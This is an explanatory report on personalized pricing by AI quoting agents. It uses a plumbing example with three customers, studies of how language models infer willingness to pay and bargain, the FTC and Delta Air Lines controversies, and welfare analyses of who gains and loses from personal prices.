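# What a fair price means when an AI agent quotes using detailed customer information

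## Quotes, willingness to pay and personalized prices

Personalized pricing means setting a price for a person using data about them. Tradespeople have long done this roughly, by sizing up a caller before quoting a price. Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer (2013), in *Repairing the Damage*, found that car repair shops quoted more to callers who mentioned a higher expected price. A quoting agent, an AI system that talks with a customer and names a price on a seller's behalf, can draw on far more information. It can use the conversation to estimate the most the customer would pay, and quote accordingly.

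People disagree about whether such a quote is fair, partly because they mean different things by a fair price. Some mean a good division of the gains between buyer and seller. Others mean the same price for everyone, the going rate in the trade, or whatever most people would judge fair. Still others care less about the figure than about whether the seller explained it openly, used something the customer shared in confidence against them, or hurt some groups more than others. A small numerical example makes these views easier to compare.

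### One repair, three customers

Suppose three customers each ask a plumbing firm to replace a length of failed water pipe. The job takes the same parts and hours in every house and costs the firm $400. Ana would pay at most $500, Ben $800 and Chloe $1,100. Each figure is that customer's *willingness to pay*, the most the customer would pay this firm for this job.

Suppose the firm quotes Ben $600 and he accepts. His *consumer surplus* is the most he would have paid minus what he did pay, or $200. The firm's profit, the price minus the cost, is also $200. The two add up to the *total surplus*, the whole gain from trade, which is $400. If the firm had quoted $750, Ben would still have accepted, but his surplus would have been $50 and the firm's profit $350. Anywhere between $400 and $800, the price only affects how Ben and the firm split the $400. Above $800, Ben declines and there is no surplus.

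| Customer | Willingness to pay | Cost to the firm | Total surplus if the repair goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $500 | $400 | $100 |
| Ben | $800 | $400 | $400 |
| Chloe | $1,100 | $400 | $700 |

The $600 price that suited Ben would drive Ana away, and she and the firm would lose the $100 they could have shared. A seller who can tell these customers apart has a reason to quote Ana less than Ben, and an equally good reason to quote Chloe more.

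Economists commonly judge pricing by adding up these surpluses. In *Price Discrimination*, a survey of the field, Varian (1987) measures welfare as consumers' surplus plus profits. He warns that consumer surplus measures welfare exactly only where there are no income effects, meaning that having more or less money would not change what a person is willing to pay. This limitation hardly matters for a chocolate bar, but it matters a good deal for a repair that costs a large part of somebody's monthly income.

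### What goes into willingness to pay

Knowing that Chloe would pay $1,100 does not settle why she would, and at least two quite different people fit the description.

The first Chloe is rich, and her pipe drips into a bucket in the garage. She could leave it for a month, but she would pay $1,100 because the sum is small to her and she wants to stop thinking about it. The second Chloe is desperate. She has a modest income, and a burst pipe has flooded her home. The water is still rising, and she would pay $1,100 because every hour of waiting ruins more of the house. Suppose the firm has a plumber free in either case, so the job still costs it $400. The firm's books would then show the same cost and the same willingness to pay for both women.

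Augias, Ghersengorin and Barreto (2024), in *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation*, put this mixture into an equation. A buyer has a taste *t* for the good and an income *y*. If she buys at price *p*, her wellbeing is *t* + *u*(*y* − *p*), where *u* stands for the satisfaction that she gets from the money left over. If she does not buy, it is *u*(*y*). Her willingness to pay, *θ*, is the price at which she no longer cares which of the two happens:

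*t* + *u*(*y* − *θ*) = *u*(*y*)

The function *u* is concave, which means that each further dollar adds no more satisfaction than the one before, and typically less. The same *θ* can therefore come from a weak taste and a large income, or from a strong taste and a small one. ("Taste" is an odd word for a flooded hallway, but in this model urgency has nowhere else to go.)

Suppose *u* is the natural logarithm, and rich Chloe has $11,000 to live on this month while desperate Chloe has $2,200. For both to be willing to pay at most $1,100, rich Chloe needs a *t* of about 0.11 and desperate Chloe needs one of about 0.69, more than six times as large. If both quotes fall from $1,000 to $900, each woman's consumer surplus rises by $100, but the reduction is worth about eight times as much to desperate Chloe when measured by *u*.

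The planner in this model sees only the combined figure *θ*, not taste and income separately. Augias and colleagues show that favouring buyers with a low *θ* helps the poor if a higher *θ* tends to go with a higher income. They think it often does, since richer people can usually pay more for what they need. Desperate Chloe is an exception because her *θ* is high but her income isn't, so a rule of charging more to those who would pay more treats her the same as her rich namesake.

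Willingness to pay also depends on what the customer knows about other sellers. If Ben learns that a competent plumber two streets away would do the job for $650, he will no longer pay this firm more than about $650, even though he wants his pipe mended just as much. If he didn't have time to find that out, his limit would stay at $800. Benjamin Shiller, a Brandeis University economist who studies personalized pricing, gave Cardillo (2025, *Buyer beware*) the example of a poor single mother who works two jobs. An algorithm might work out that she rarely has time to compare prices, and charge her more. Her high limit would then reflect a shortage of time rather than wealth.

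Mistakes can also raise willingness to pay. Bar-Gill (2019), in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, imagines two people who would get the same benefit from a health club and who will both go no more than once a month. One knows this, but the other believes he will go every week and so would pay more for the same membership. Bar-Gill objects that standard accounts of price discrimination treat willingness to pay as a matter of preferences and budgets and leave out such mistakes.

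This omission can make a customer's loss look like a gain. If Ben would pay up to $800 only because he wrongly thinks his ceiling is about to come down, and the repair is really worth $500 to him, then a quote of $750 gives him a calculated consumer surplus of $50 when he actually loses $250. For convenience, the definition above accepts the customer's own limit even when it rests on a mistake. A seller who helped to create that mistake should not be able to use the definition to defend the price.

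### The three degrees of price discrimination

Economists use *price discrimination* as a neutral term for charging customers different prices for reasons other than cost. Varian's survey and most textbooks sort it into three degrees, a scheme that dates from 1920. The discussion paper *A Taxonomy of Monopolistic Pricing* (2008) gives everyday examples of two of them from bus travel.

- **Third degree.** The seller charges different groups different prices. A student shows a card and travels for less than the passenger in the next seat.
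- **Second degree.** Every customer faces the same list of prices, but the price per unit depends on how much the customer buys. A bundle of bus tickets costs less per trip than a single ticket, and passengers sort themselves by choosing. Many economists also count different versions of a product, such as a basic and a full edition, under this heading.
- **First degree**, or perfect price discrimination. The seller charges every customer the full amount that he or she would pay. Ana pays $500, Ben $800 and Chloe $1,100, and the firm keeps the entire gain from trade.

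First-degree price discrimination has no exact everyday example. The closest Varian finds is haggling over goods such as refrigerators and stereos, which he reads as an attempt at it. He gives two reasons why sellers seldom fully succeed. First, a seller who says "take it or leave it" usually doesn't mean it, because once the customer refuses, the seller gains by continuing to bargain. Second, the seller doesn't know what the customer would pay. A quoting agent mainly affects the second reason, though a firm could also program one never to reopen an offer.

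Varian lists three conditions for price discrimination. The firm must have some market power, since a customer with a cheaper offer will not pay a marked-up price. It must be able to sort its customers, which used to be the hard part. And it must be able to stop those who buy cheaply from reselling to those who would pay more. Repairs meet this last condition without any effort from the seller. If the firm sold refrigerators, Ana could buy one for $450 and resell it to Chloe at a profit, but she cannot resell a mended pipe. Market power varies by town and by hour, and a plumber may have a lot of it at two in the morning.

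Personalized pricing includes more than first-degree price discrimination. *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era*, a background note for the OECD (Gonzaga 2018), defines it as price discrimination based on customers' personal characteristics and conduct, with prices that rise with willingness to pay. Under that definition, the price may be well below the customer's limit. One reason to quote less is that the firm may misjudge the limit. If it puts Ana's limit at $550 and quotes $550, it loses the sale, whereas a quote of $450 would have earned it $50. Competition also holds prices down. Gonzaga describes an experiment in which members of the public played rival sellers who knew exactly what each of six fictional customers would pay. The players charged about 64% of that amount, whether they faced one competitor or three.

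### Dynamic pricing, cost differences and haggling

Newspapers and even statutes often confuse personalized pricing with *dynamic pricing*, in which prices change with supply, demand or time but are the same for everyone at a given moment. If the firm charges $550 on a quiet Tuesday and $700 on the Saturday after a hard frost, Ana, Ben and Chloe all get the same quote if they call at the same hour. A pub that sells cheaper drinks in slow periods is also using dynamic pricing; as the pricing researcher Sam Kirshner puts it in UNSW Business School's *When AI knows what you'll pay*, everyone who walks in the door gets the same price.

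Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found no agreed definition of "dynamic pricing". The CMA's *dynamic pricing* (2025) defines it as rapid and frequent adjustment to changing demand, as with flights, hotels and ride-hailing. This excludes the sale of Oasis concert tickets, which many fans would have called dynamic, in which Ticketmaster sold a batch of standing tickets at one price and the rest at a much higher one. According to *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), a survey of state laws by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), Maryland's new law on food prices uses "dynamic pricing" for a price specific to one consumer and based on that consumer's personal data, which is personalized pricing. Connecticut and New Jersey, which also legislated in 2026, call their target "surveillance pricing".

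Dynamic pricing can also charge people more when their need is urgent. The CMA points out that people who must travel at short notice pay more than people who can plan ahead. Chloe is desperate and cannot wait for Tuesday, so she pays the Saturday price even if the seller knows nothing about her. Personalized pricing differs from dynamic pricing because the seller uses information about the person, but outsiders often cannot tell whether a seller is doing so. Delta Air Lines, for instance, told investors that it was working towards a price offered "to you, the individual", then insisted that its AI-driven fares did not use data about individuals.

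*Cost-based differences* in price need not be discriminatory. Varian uses the economist George Stigler's definition, under which a seller discriminates when the ratio of price to marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) differs between similar goods. Suppose Ben's repair costs the firm $480 because he lives far out of town, while Chloe's costs $400. If the firm quotes Ben $600 and Chloe $500, both pay 1.25 times cost, so it isn't discriminating even though the prices differ. If it quotes both of them $600, it is discriminating, because Chloe pays 1.5 times cost and Ben still pays 1.25.

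A price can be based on cost and still use personal data. A lender that charges more to borrowers with poor repayment records is using those records to estimate its own likely loss. Bar-Gill calls this a different type of personalized pricing and finds it much less objectionable than pricing based on willingness to pay. Lawmakers seem to agree, since all three state laws allow price differences that reflect cost.

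*Haggling* has more in common with a personalized quote, because in both the seller tries to discover the customer's limit. But a customer who haggles knows that the first number is an opening offer and can counter it or bluff, while one who receives a single figure from a polite assistant may take it for the firm's ordinary price. Haggling also takes up both sides' time, which Varian says any full account of its welfare effects must include. Software sharply reduces the time the seller spends.

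### Why a quote differs from a posted price

A shop that puts a price tag on a kettle commits to a price before it knows who will walk in. The customer can read the tag without saying anything, compare it with the price in the shop next door, and see that the next person in the queue pays the same.

A *quote* is a price that a seller names for one customer's request. The customer has to speak first, because the firm cannot price a repair without knowing what has broken. But the customer's description mixes facts about what the job will cost the firm with facts about what it is worth to the customer. Desperate Chloe explains that the pipe under the stairs burst an hour ago and that the hall is under water. The plumber needs to know about the pipe to load the van. Knowing about the flood may help with choosing pumps, but it also reveals that she will not be shopping around tonight.

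Gonzaga sorts the data behind personalized prices into what customers volunteer, what firms observe and what firms infer, and notes that digital business has increased the relative importance of the last two. A single conversation can yield all three. Chloe volunteers that there has been a flood and gives her address. The agent can see the hour of the call and any earlier jobs at the house in its records. It might infer her income from her address, and since she mentions no other firm, it might also infer that she has not called one.

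Once she has her quote, she has little to compare it with, because there is no posted price and she does not see what the firm quoted Ben. Even if they were neighbours and compared quotes, no two repairs look quite alike to a customer, so a $300 gap could come from differences between the jobs or between the customers. The example fixes the cost at $400 in every house, but a real customer cannot check the cost, so a firm could easily pass off one kind of difference as the other.

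A few minutes of conversation might reveal how far Ben is from the depot, that Ana already has a cheaper offer, what rich Chloe earns, or that there is water in desperate Chloe's hall. Any of these facts could change what a profit-seeking firm would like to charge. Which facts about Ana, Ben and Chloe should be allowed to affect the price each is quoted?

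## What an agent can learn from a conversation

Asking which facts may affect a quote makes sense only if the seller can learn them. Researchers have started to measure how much an AI system can infer about a customer's price limit from a conversation.

### How remarks become an estimate

A stated budget is the clearest clue to what a customer will pay. If Ben mentions that he has set aside $700 for the pipe, the firm has little left to infer. Even a figure mentioned casually can raise the quote, as it did for callers in Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer's study of car repair shops. Some customers know this and name a low figure on purpose.

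Most clues are less direct. Urgency suggests that a customer will not wait or shop around. In a 2025 report on pricing tools, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave the hypothetical example of a shopper who picks fast delivery for infant formula. A retailer might infer that the shopper is a rushed parent who cares less about price. An occupation can suggest income and experience, since a landlord who pays plumbers every month knows what they charge. Questions about features are informative too. A customer who asks how many years the new pipe will last is probably thinking about quality, while one who wants to know if a clamp would hold until payday is thinking about money.

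A seller can revise its estimate of a customer's limit after each remark. Suppose the firm thinks a new caller is equally likely to resemble Ana, Ben or Chloe, which puts its average estimate of the caller's limit at $800. The caller then mentions water damage. If 10% of customers like Ana would mention it, 30% of those like Ben and 80% of those like Chloe, the chances become about 8%, 25% and 67%, and the average estimate rises to $975. Next the caller asks whether there is a cheaper way to do the job. If 90% of customers like Ana would ask that, 50% of those like Ben and 20% of those like Chloe, and the two remarks are otherwise unrelated, the estimate falls to about $850. A language model doesn't have to do this calculation explicitly, but a good estimate should move in the same way.

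The customer's reaction to a first price narrows the range further. If Ben accepts $700, his limit is at least $700. If he counters with $600, he would presumably pay at least that. A refusal is weaker evidence, because he may be bluffing.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a trained seller agent that offered the same baby product to three simulated buyers, starting at the list price of $34.99 with each. Two buyers stuck to their opening offers. The third raised his from $10.45 to $18, so the agent concentrated on him, repeated the list price and waited. He came up to $32.50, and the deal closed below list. His private limit was $38.37, while one of the buyers who had refused to move could not go above $25.83. The agent had not seen any of these limits, but it identified the buyer with the highest one from how the three responded.

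### A test with headphones

Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested how much a seller can infer when a customer sends a *buying agent*, an AI system that searches, bargains or buys on the customer's behalf. The customers were simulated using written instructions. The researchers gave each customer a target of $50, $100, $150, $200, $300 or $500, which was the most the customer would supposedly pay for wireless headphones.

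In one version of the experiment, the buying agent received only a description of the customer. The $50 customer was described as a graduate student for whom every dollar mattered, the $200 customer as a consultant who travelled a lot, and the $500 customer as an audiophile who had spent thousands on home audio equipment. In the other version, the agent received the dollar figure instead, with strict orders to keep it confidential.

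The buying agent then talked for up to four turns with a seller agent that stocked five models, priced from $49.99 to $399.99. The seller agent could take up to 10% off and was told not to ask about the budget unless the buyer raised it. Alavi and Nozari ran 60 dialogues for each target in each version, 720 in all. A separate AI model then read each transcript, without the seller's price list, and estimated the most the customer would pay.

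| Target | Average estimate, customer described in words | Same dialogues with personal details removed | Average estimate, confidential budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $91 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $112 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $173 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $241 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $366 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $486 | $222 |
| **Slope** | **1.00** | **0.93** | **0.21** |
| **Average error** | **$48** | **$50** | **$92** |

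The *slope* comes from fitting a straight line to the estimates. It is the amount by which the estimate rises, on average, when the target rises by one dollar. With a slope of 1.00, a customer who would pay $100 more gets an estimate about $100 higher. With a slope of 0.21, the estimate rises by only $21. Worked out from the averages in the table, the two lines are roughly:

described customers: estimate = $33 + 1.00 × target

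confidential budgets: estimate = $132 + 0.21 × target

Although the slope was 1.00, the estimates for the described customers were about $34 too high on average, and 42% of the estimates missed the target by more than a quarter. Overestimates are especially costly to a seller. A shop that quoted the student $88 would lose the sale, just as the plumbing firm would lose Ana if it put her limit at $550.

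Reading the transcripts helped only a little when budgets were confidential. The error was $92, while answering "$175" every time without reading them would have missed by about $117 on average.

Alavi and Nozari attribute the gap between the two versions to what they call *role coherence*. An agent that has to shop as a particular person asks what that person would ask and hesitates where that person would. The student's agent considered at length whether a better pair was worth another $40. The audiophile's agent asked about technical specifications and did not hesitate at $399.99. An agent given only a secret number has no character to play, so it asks much the same questions whatever the number is.

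The estimating model seems to get most of its information from how the customer shops, rather than from personal details such as "grad student". The researchers had another model remove occupations, lifestyles, possessions, signs of age and remarks about the customer's finances from the transcripts, leaving the questions about products and the reactions to prices. The slope barely fell, to 0.93. The removal was not perfect, since one customer still opens by asking for something "reasonably priced".

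In one further check, Alavi and Nozari removed all words about money from the descriptions before the dialogues took place. The slope fell to 0.85, and the student's estimate jumped to $142. In another, they deleted all dollar amounts from the original transcripts. The estimating model still ranked the six customers correctly, but its dollar estimates were far off, including $1,390 for the audiophile. Conversation therefore seems to show who would pay more than whom, but prices are needed to turn that ranking into dollars. A seller knows its own prices, so it can still do this.

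The study included no real shoppers, so it is unclear how far the result applies to them. The researchers chose the targets themselves, and one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the buyer, the seller and the estimator. The slope of 1.00 therefore shows that one copy of a model can recognise a character that another copy is acting, and that its estimate of what such a character spends agrees with the researchers'. That agreement can be loose. For three descriptions the researchers wrote of a customer with a $300 limit, the average estimates were $290 for an investment analyst, $386 for a music enthusiast and $480 for an audio engineer.

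Real customers also fit their types less neatly; some graduate students, for example, spend a month's food money on headphones. But a real seller may have a customer's past purchases and thousands of earlier conversations that ended in a sale or a refusal, and can use these to correct its estimates. Alavi and Nozari expect other models to behave the same way, because all learn to play characters from human text, but they tested only one model.

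### From an estimate to a profitable price

A seller that has a reasonable idea of Chloe's limit still has to choose a price, and the models tested so far vary greatly in how well they do this.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had five models from 2025 bargain with one another. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, itself included, over the same 600 second-hand and retail listings, which made 15,000 negotiations. The seller had a private cost *s* and the buyer a private limit *b*. In 400 of the listings *b* was at least as high as *s*, so a deal could benefit both. If they agreed on a price *p*, the seller's share of the surplus was

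(*p* − *s*) / (*b* − *s*)

OpenAI's o3 performed best as a seller. It opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55% of its remaining margin in each round. It took 77% of the surplus and still closed 95.6% of the deals that could benefit both sides.

With those averages, the first quote for the water pipe would be $1,216, followed by $767, $565 and $474. If each customer took the first price within their limit, Chloe and Ben would pay $767 and Ana would pay $474. The firm would charge Ana less because she held out longer, without knowing anything about her. To charge Ben and Chloe different prices, it would have to lower its quotes more slowly, and a customer who saw the pattern would wait. In the tournament, o3's share of the surplus did depend on its opponent. It took 88% from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a buyer that conceded quickly,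 but 68% from another copy of itself.

Bergemann and his co-authors interpret this as price discrimination through successive offers. But the sellers had no description of the buyer, so the tournament measures bargaining skill and provides little evidence of how well agents read people. The instructions also recommended aggressive opening offers and gradual concessions, so o3 did not have to discover that strategy itself.

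*PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) gave the seller some facts about the customer and far less coaching. Three models sold bundles of optional extras for a Mercedes to 7,500 simulated buyers. The models could see each buyer's age band, income band, household, car ownership and main use for the car, along with the cost of the extras, but not the buyer's willingness to pay. They had up to five rounds to agree on a price with each buyer.

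All three closed more than 99% of their deals, almost always in the first round, because they asked for too little. The best of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, made an average profit of $6,749 per buyer, while a seller that picked its moves at random made $6,572. A simple rule started at about 2.2 times the list price of the extras and came down in steps towards 1.1 times. It made $14,774 per buyer, although it lost more than a quarter of its customers.

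That rule ignored the buyer's age and income, so the personal details helped the models very little. A longer explanation of the task made DeepSeek's model act more cautiously, and its profit fell to $4,143. Lei ran the main tests with the models' extended reasoning switched off, but a trial of 100 sales with a reasoning model produced no real bargaining either. The difference from o3 is probably due partly to the instructions, since Bergemann and colleagues had told their models how to haggle, as a firm can also do.

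The third test used repeated trade instead of conversation. Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, built a market called Bazaar, in which a model competes with three simple pricing programs for 24 artificial customers over about 80 rounds. In each round the model offers every customer one of 125 product versions and sets the price. It sees which offer won and at what price, but never what the customer would have paid, so it must learn each customer's tastes from wins and losses. Midway through, half of the customers change their tastes without warning.

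Profits for the 11 models, at various settings, ranged from $266 to $2,976. Profit depended mostly on the margin per sale. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 78% of its auctions and Claude Opus 4.6 only 68%, yet Opus earned more because it charged more when it won. Allowing GPT-5.4 to reason at length raised its profit from $266 to $1,936. Even the best result was less than a third of what a seller could have earned with perfect knowledge of the customers and the rivals' bids. No real seller has such knowledge, so a fairer comparison is with a standard learning algorithm that uses no language, which earned $1,426, about half as much as the best model.

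Ahmed and colleagues argue that Bazaar is fundamentally different from personalized pricing by income or race, because its sellers see only what customers have chosen, and customers pay different prices for different products. But the model also sets the margin it takes from each customer, which is personalized pricing as this report uses the term.

Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the scores probably understate what a seller could achieve now. A firm could also use a language model only to read the conversation, which the headphone experiment suggests such models do well, and pass the model's estimate to an ordinary pricing program.

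### Evidence from real people

Researchers often use simulated buyers because each buyer's limit, the most it would pay, is known. Nobody can look up a real person's limit, so studies of people need a substitute for it. *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025), for example, tests whether models can predict what 522 people paid in an experiment that let them name their own price. The participants spent real money, but people who can choose any price have no reason to pay their limit.

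The closest thing to a quoting agent in use with real customers is on Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. *FishBargain* (Kong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that haggles by chat for private sellers, who often miss messages or bargain badly. Thousands of sellers have tried it. Its stated goal is to sell at the highest possible price.

FishBargain divides the work much as a firm with a separate pricing program would. One component identifies the buyer's offer, including in messages such as "How about a 20% discount?". Another decides whether to counter, refuse or accept. For a counteroffer, a short formula sets the price from the buyer's latest offer and the seller's lowest acceptable price, and a language model then writes the message. The message may stress quality, make a joke or warn that the item could sell soon.

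Kong and colleagues studied 11,130 real conversations between buyers and sellers, but their results come from offline tests in which another model judged whether a deal had taken place. Their full system reached a deal in 69% of cases, compared with 55% for a plain language model. Adding only the component that tracks the buyer's offers brought the figure to 68%, so most of the improvement came from using the prices the buyer had already named. The system does not infer who the buyer is or how badly he needs the item.

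In 2014 Benjamin Shiller used records of real people's behaviour, rather than conversations, to estimate what Netflix could have earned by setting a separate price for each customer. He told Cardillo that detailed web-browsing data would have raised profits by about 13%, and demographic data alone by only about 0.25%. These figures are hypothetical and predate language models. As in the headphone result, what people did was far more informative than the category they belonged to.

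### What sellers are known to do

Showing that a seller could estimate the most a customer would pay doesn't prove that any seller sets prices that way. The best official account of what sellers actually do is a report that FTC staff published in January 2025, after the agency ordered companies that supply pricing and customer-profiling tools to hand over documents. The report draws on documents from six of these companies: Mastercard, Revionics, Bloomreach, PROS, Accenture and McKinsey.

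Together the six had at least 250 clients, among them grocers, clothing shops and hardware stores. Some tools set prices for a whole group of shops, while others sorted individual shoppers into segments and chose which discounts each would see. The tools could draw on location, past purchases, items left in a basket and mouse movements. Staff wrote that such data could be used to estimate a customer's price sensitivity and set a personal price, discount or quote based on it. Some tools for firms that sell to other firms could generate a price within milliseconds for use in negotiating a quote. Several suppliers claimed that their products raised clients' revenue by 2 to 5%, or their margins by 1 to 4%.

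These documents show that companies sell the tools and that many businesses buy from those companies, but not how many clients set individual prices or what any shopper paid. Some suppliers objected that their products were not designed or used for individual pricing. The staff's most vivid cases are hypothetical, including one in which a health company promotes stress-relief supplements to homeowners in a flooded area. The report does not conclude that anyone broke the law.

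Two of the FTC's commissioners objected to its publication. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Melissa Holyoak joined, Ferguson (2025) complained that the agency was releasing early impressions and invented cases instead of robust findings, and accused the outgoing Democratic majority of rushing to meet a political deadline. He was right about the limits of the evidence, since the staff wrote that they were still studying the effects on prices.

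Delta Air Lines has attracted more suspicion than any of those suppliers. It works with Fetcherr, an Israeli company whose AI software recommends fares. In July 2025 Delta said it would extend the software from 3% of its flights to 20% by the end of the year, according to UNSW Business School. The airline eventually meant to price all its tickets this way, according to a letter to Delta from members of the House of Representatives (Office of Rep. Chuy García, 2025). Three senators had already written to the company. They feared that "individual need" would replace supply and demand in setting fares, Axios' *Read* (2025) reported.

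Delta (2025) replied on 31 July that it had never used, was not testing and did not plan any fare product that sets individual prices from personal data. It said that Fetcherr received no personal information, that the software worked from aggregated purchase data and demand forecasts, and that human analysts oversaw its recommendations. It also said that it files its fares publicly several times a day and anyone can compare them without signing in. If all this is accurate, Delta is using AI for dynamic pricing and not personalized pricing.

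In Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), former government technologists and other researchers criticized Delta's reply for not defining "personal data", a term that companies sometimes limit to names, email addresses and telephone numbers. A newer standard for selling airline tickets lets a travel site pass a customer's frequent-flyer number to the airline, which can use it to tailor the offer. Fetcherr had also written in a since-deleted blog post that past purchases and a customer's value over time could help create a truly personalized offer.

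Their most interesting argument is that a price can be personal even if it is based on anonymous data. An airline might learn from anonymous records that people who search on a certain device at a certain hour accept higher fares, then charge more to anyone who fits the pattern. The plumbing firm could do the same with Chloe without knowing her name or history. It would only need to know that past callers with water in the hall rarely refused a high quote.

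This shows that Delta's denial doesn't rule out individual prices, but it isn't evidence that Delta charges them. Later events have not settled whether it does. In August 2026, *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs* (Leff, 2026) quoted the airline's chief executive, Ed Bastian, as saying that it used only a small fraction of its data on pricing and revenue. Leff's headline is a prediction that every passenger will get a different fare, but that is his own reading of the plans. In December 2026, a class action accused Delta of using AI to set individual fares, according to *New lawsuit filed against Delta Air Lines alleging use of AI* (Sachs, 2026). No court has tested the claim yet.

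The most useful evidence would be a record of the prices different customers saw when they searched for the same seat at the same moment. The FTC may obtain something like this. Airways' *FTC Demands Pricing Data From Delta, United and JetBlue* reports that the agency demanded the data from the three airlines in October 2026.

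## Who gains and who loses when prices are personal

Suppose the plumbing firm's agent becomes able to tell Ana, Ben and Chloe apart before it quotes a price. On one common view, a fair price leaves each customer a reasonable share of the gains from the repair, and doesn't leave some customers with far less than others. Applying this view takes some arithmetic, because personal prices affect both what each customer pays and how many repairs go ahead.

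### Four ways to price one repair

If the firm charges everyone the same price, only three prices are worth considering, one at each customer's limit. At $500 all three buy and the firm earns $100 from each, for a total of $300. At $800 Ana doesn't buy, but the firm earns $400 each from Ben and Chloe, for a total of $800. At $1,100 only Chloe buys, and the firm earns $700. A firm that wants the most profit therefore charges $800.

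The table compares that price with three alternatives. It assumes that a customer buys when the price exactly equals his or her limit.

| Pricing | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 for everyone | declines | $800 | $800 | $800 | $300 | $1,100 |
| Each customer's full limit | $500 | $800 | $1,100 | $1,200 | $0 | $1,200 |
| $800, with a discount for Ana | $450 | $800 | $800 | $850 | $350 | $1,200 |
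| $500 for everyone | $500 | $500 | $500 | $300 | $900 | $1,200 |

Charging each customer the most they would pay raises the total surplus by $100, because Ana's repair now goes ahead. No scheme could produce a larger total surplus, but the firm takes all of it. Chloe loses the $300 she would have kept at the single price, and Ana gains nothing because she pays exactly what the repair is worth to her. Someone who cares how buyer and seller share the gains can hardly call that a good division.

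The discount for Ana is the most attractive case for personalized pricing. She gains $50, the firm gains $50, and Ben and Chloe pay what they would have paid anyway. Economists call this a *Pareto improvement* because at least one person gains and nobody loses. But a firm that can recognise Ana can probably recognise Chloe too, and it would earn $300 more by charging her $1,100.

A single price of $500 would benefit customers far more than any of the other schemes, but the firm would choose it only under pressure from a competitor or a regulator. Whether personal prices help or hurt customers therefore depends partly on the single price they replace.

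### The range of possible outcomes

When a monopolist learns something about its customers, it can sort them into segments and charge each segment the price that earns the most there. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) proves that, with the right segments, this can divide the gains between the seller and its customers in any way that meets three conditions. The seller makes at least as much profit as it would at the best single price, since it could always ignore the information. Customers are no worse off than if they bought nothing, since they can refuse. The two sides together gain no more than all the worthwhile sales would produce.

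On a graph of profit against consumer surplus, the possible divisions form a triangle. With equal numbers of customers like Ana, Ben and Chloe, its corners, per group of three, are:

- profit of $1,200 and consumer surplus of zero, which is perfect price discrimination;
- profit of $800 and consumer surplus of $400, the best that customers can do;
- profit of $800 and consumer surplus of zero, where customers lose and the firm gains nothing by it.

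With six people of each type, the market can reach the corner that is best for customers if one segment contains all six Anas, one Ben and one Chloe, and a second contains the other five Bens and five Chloes. In the first segment, the firm earns $800 whether it sells eight repairs at $500 or two at $800, so it loses nothing by charging $500. In the second, the most profitable price is $800, which earns $4,000. Total profit is $4,800, the same as with a single price of $800, but consumer surplus rises from $1,800 to $2,400, or from $300 to $400 per group of three.

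The extra $600 goes to the Ben and the Chloe in the cheap segment, who each save $300. The Anas pay their full limit, and the other Bens and Chloes pay what they did before. So the division that is best for customers as a group gives nothing to those who can pay least, and under it one Ben pays less than five others identical to him.

It is also fragile. If one more Ben joined the cheap segment, the firm would earn $1,200 there at $800 and only $900 at $500, so it would raise the price and the Anas would drop out. Other segments can hurt customers without helping the firm. For example, the firm earns $2,800 from a segment of 21 Anas, 3 Bens and 4 Chloes at any of the three prices. If it charges $500, these customers share a surplus of $3,300, but if it charges $1,100, only the Chloes buy, and they get no surplus.

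An outside party that controlled the data, such as a shopping platform, might try to design segments that benefit customers. A seller with its own quoting agent has no reason to limit what it knows in this way, and would rather know which of the eight people in the low-price segment is Chloe.

### A field experiment with employers

The best evidence on where a real seller might fall in the triangle comes from ZipRecruiter, a website where employers advertise jobs. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) reports an experiment with the company in 2015, when it charged small firms $99 a month. New customers described their business and the job they wanted to fill before they saw a price. For about a month, the researchers randomly varied that price between $19 and $399 across 7,867 small firms.

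A machine-learning model then used details such as the state, job type and benefits offered to estimate how different kinds of firm responded to price. Serving one more customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so Dubé and Misra could treat revenue as profit.

They estimated that the most profitable single price was $327, which would bring in $39.01 per prospective customer. Personal prices, which ran from $126 to $6,292, would bring in $46.57, or 19% more. Consumer surplus would fall by about 25%, from roughly $95 to $71 per prospective customer. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, gives the fall as 23%. Customers would lose about three times as much as the company gained, so personal prices would shrink the combined total for the company and its customers, unlike in the plumbing example.

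Yet 63% of the firms would pay less than $327. Most would save a moderate amount, while a minority would face very large increases. Dubé and Misra also averaged the surpluses in ways that give more weight to customers who gain little. The geometric mean, which gives them somewhat more weight, rose by 1% under personal prices, and the harmonic mean, which gives them much more, rose by 39%. Smaller firms and those hiring part-time staff tended to get lower quotes, so some of the benefit probably went to customers with less money. But a firm with a low surplus isn't necessarily poor, since a wealthy firm may also have little use for the service.

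Those estimates come from a model, but Dubé and Misra also tried personal prices on new customers in a second experiment. They capped the prices at $499 because the managers did not want to charge more. Personal prices brought in $41.59 per prospective customer, compared with $37.79 at a single price of $249 and $22.57 at $99. The 10% advantage over $249 fell just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance.

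The cap greatly reduced the harm to customers, most of which had come from a few extreme quotes. In the model, consumer surplus was only 2% lower with the cap than under a single price of $327, while revenue was still 8% higher. Legal limits may work less well than a ceiling the seller chooses for itself. Benjamin Shiller, the economist Cardillo interviewed, looked at limits on the range of prices a firm can offer and warned that firms might respond by cutting their deepest discounts.

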